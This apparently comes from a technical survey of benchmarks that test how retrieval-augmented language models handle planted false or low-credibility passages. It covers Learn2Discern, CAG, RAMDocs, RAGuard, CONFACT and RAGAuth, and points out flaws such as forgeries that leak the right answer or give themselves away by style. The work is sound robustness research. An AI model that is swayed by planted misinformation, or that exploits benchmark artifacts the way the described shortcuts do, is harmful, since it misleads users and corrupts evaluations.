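Learn2Discern, a July 2026 benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, has 4,248 questions with numeric answers and 132 news sites, half of them highly rated. With five versions of each answer, there are over 2.8 million possible trials. Sites and claims are paired at random, so a system gains no accuracy by following the ratings. The benchmark measures whether a model changes its answer more when the site is highly rated, changes it more when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was, and keeps an answer that was already right.

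The researchers also sort every trial by outcome, and someone building a RAG system could do the same. Models kept a correct answer in 28.3% of trials and abandoned one in 8.2%. When their first answer was wrong, they moved closer to the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved further away in 22.1%, and did not change their answer in 20.1%. Each trial gives the model a site's name and a number but no article, so the trials test only part of what a full RAG system does.

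A realistic test would use ratings that are right perhaps 80% of the time, which would place it between this benchmark and CAG's. Hwang and colleagues' test is close to this, since each of its invented sources has a fixed chance of being right. CONFACT has real publishers and real conflicts, and Yao and colleagues' RAGAuth test has real pages, but both tests are small.

| Benchmark | Size | Origin of false material | Origin of labels | Best published result | Can the labels be wrong? |
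|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAG, open questions | 2,748 questions | Mostly off-topic text | Retriever's match scores | 40.8–91.7%, depending on the set | Yes |
| CAG, outdated news | 321 questions | Old or irrelevant articles | Relevance and date | 83.5% | Yes |
| CAG, polluted news | 480 questions | GPT-3.5 and Qwen | Relevance, and the builders' knowledge of the forgeries | 61.3% | Only by rating a genuine article too low |
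| RAMDocs | 500 questions | Answers swapped in real text | None for credibility | 34.4% | No labels to test |
| RAGuard | 2,648 claims | Reddit posts | GPT-4's verdicts | 74.5% without retrieval, 70.1% with | Yes |
| CONFACT | 611 claims, 287 of them checked by people | Real web pages | Media Bias/Fact Check | About 72% (macro F1) | Yes |
| RAGAuth | 120 questions | Real web pages | PageRank | 75.0% | Yes |
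| Learn2Discern | 4,248 questions | True numbers multiplied or divided by 2 or 3 | Merged expert ratings | Correlation of 0.089 between rating and size of change, when the prompt asks models to rate the site first | Yes, as often for good sites as for bad |

The results use different measures and come mostly from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they don't show which benchmarks are harder. RAMDocs and RAGuard are still in use, for example in *Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026).

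### Flaws to look for

If one model writes all the false passages and people write the true ones, a system can tell them apart by style. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for false passages in the form of CNN news and took the true ones from Wikipedia. They then had GPT-3.5 estimate credibility, using a prompt with two examples. The example scored 0 began like a news story, with researchers making "a groundbreaking discovery", and the example scored 10 read like an encyclopedia. GPT-3.5's scores may therefore be accurate partly because it recognized the style.

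A builder can check whether writing style reveals which passages are false by training a small classifier on half of the passages, without the questions, and testing it on the other half. If there are equal numbers of true and false passages, accuracy far above 50% means that style probably does reveal the label. Having the model that wrote the false passages rewrite the true ones removes much of the difference. Including genuine tweets and forged encyclopedia entries would also help, so that no type of source is always right.

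Swapping one name in a real passage, as RAMDocs does, keeps the style but can leave other patterns that a system can exploit. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a Chinese-English benchmark based on RAMDocs, on which a program using only fixed rules scored perfectly. The researchers' own method had beaten a single model call, but it did worse than a single call after they reworded the passages to remove these patterns.

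A builder should also test the system both with false sources that agree on one wrong answer and with false sources that give different ones, because methods that count agreement have more trouble when the false sources agree. Deng and colleagues used up to three false passages that supported the same wrong answer. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the wrong answers given by invented sources were drawn from a set of nine.

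Some passages that are meant to be false are not. Two of Pan and colleagues' prompts for writing forgeries begin by saying that the user wants to avoid news that makes a certain claim, then ask for an example "of this kind of news". A model could reasonably respond with an article that denies the claim. The correct answer to one sample question is that Mike Pence had left the presidential race, and its three forgeries are meant to say that Nikki Haley had. One of them instead reports that Haley is staying in, so two of the question's four passages are misleading, not three.

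The hardest flaw to notice is a false passage that names the right answer while denying it. Deng and colleagues' prompt gave GPT-3.5 both the right and wrong answers and asked it to support the wrong one "rather than" the right one. This can produce a sentence such as "It was not Röntgen but Einstein who won." Giving that sentence a low credibility score reveals that the right answer is Röntgen. The researchers suspected this problem when, on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, CrAM scored 36.9% with a false passage present, while plain RAG scored 33.1% with only the four true passages. They replaced the right answer in the false passages with "xxx" and ran the test again.

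| Model, on Natural Questions | Plain RAG, true passages only | CrAM, original false passage | CrAM, right answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 28.9% | 33.6% | 29.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 33.8% |

Masking lowered CrAM's results by about three to four points here and one to two on TriviaQA, which supports the suspicion. CrAM still beat plain RAG and labels in the prompt by a wide margin. The leak helps any method that keeps a doubtful passage and marks it as such. Llama3-8B with scores in the prompt fell from 29.9% to 25.2% after masking. Filtering can't benefit from the leak because it removes the passage, so the original test was biased against it. With masking, CrAM's lead on Llama3-8B over a perfect filter, which would match the first column of results, shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.7.

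The same leak appears in Jiang and colleagues' 2026 tests. In their question about the University of Oregon's mascot, the planted passage includes the right answer, Donald Duck, but describes his involvement in the deal as a popular misconception. Yigit-Sert's generator also received the right answer, with an instruction to contradict it.

A program can search every false passage for the right answer and its common variants. Masking the matches leaves a visible gap, so it is better to regenerate any passage with a match, using only the question and the wrong answer.
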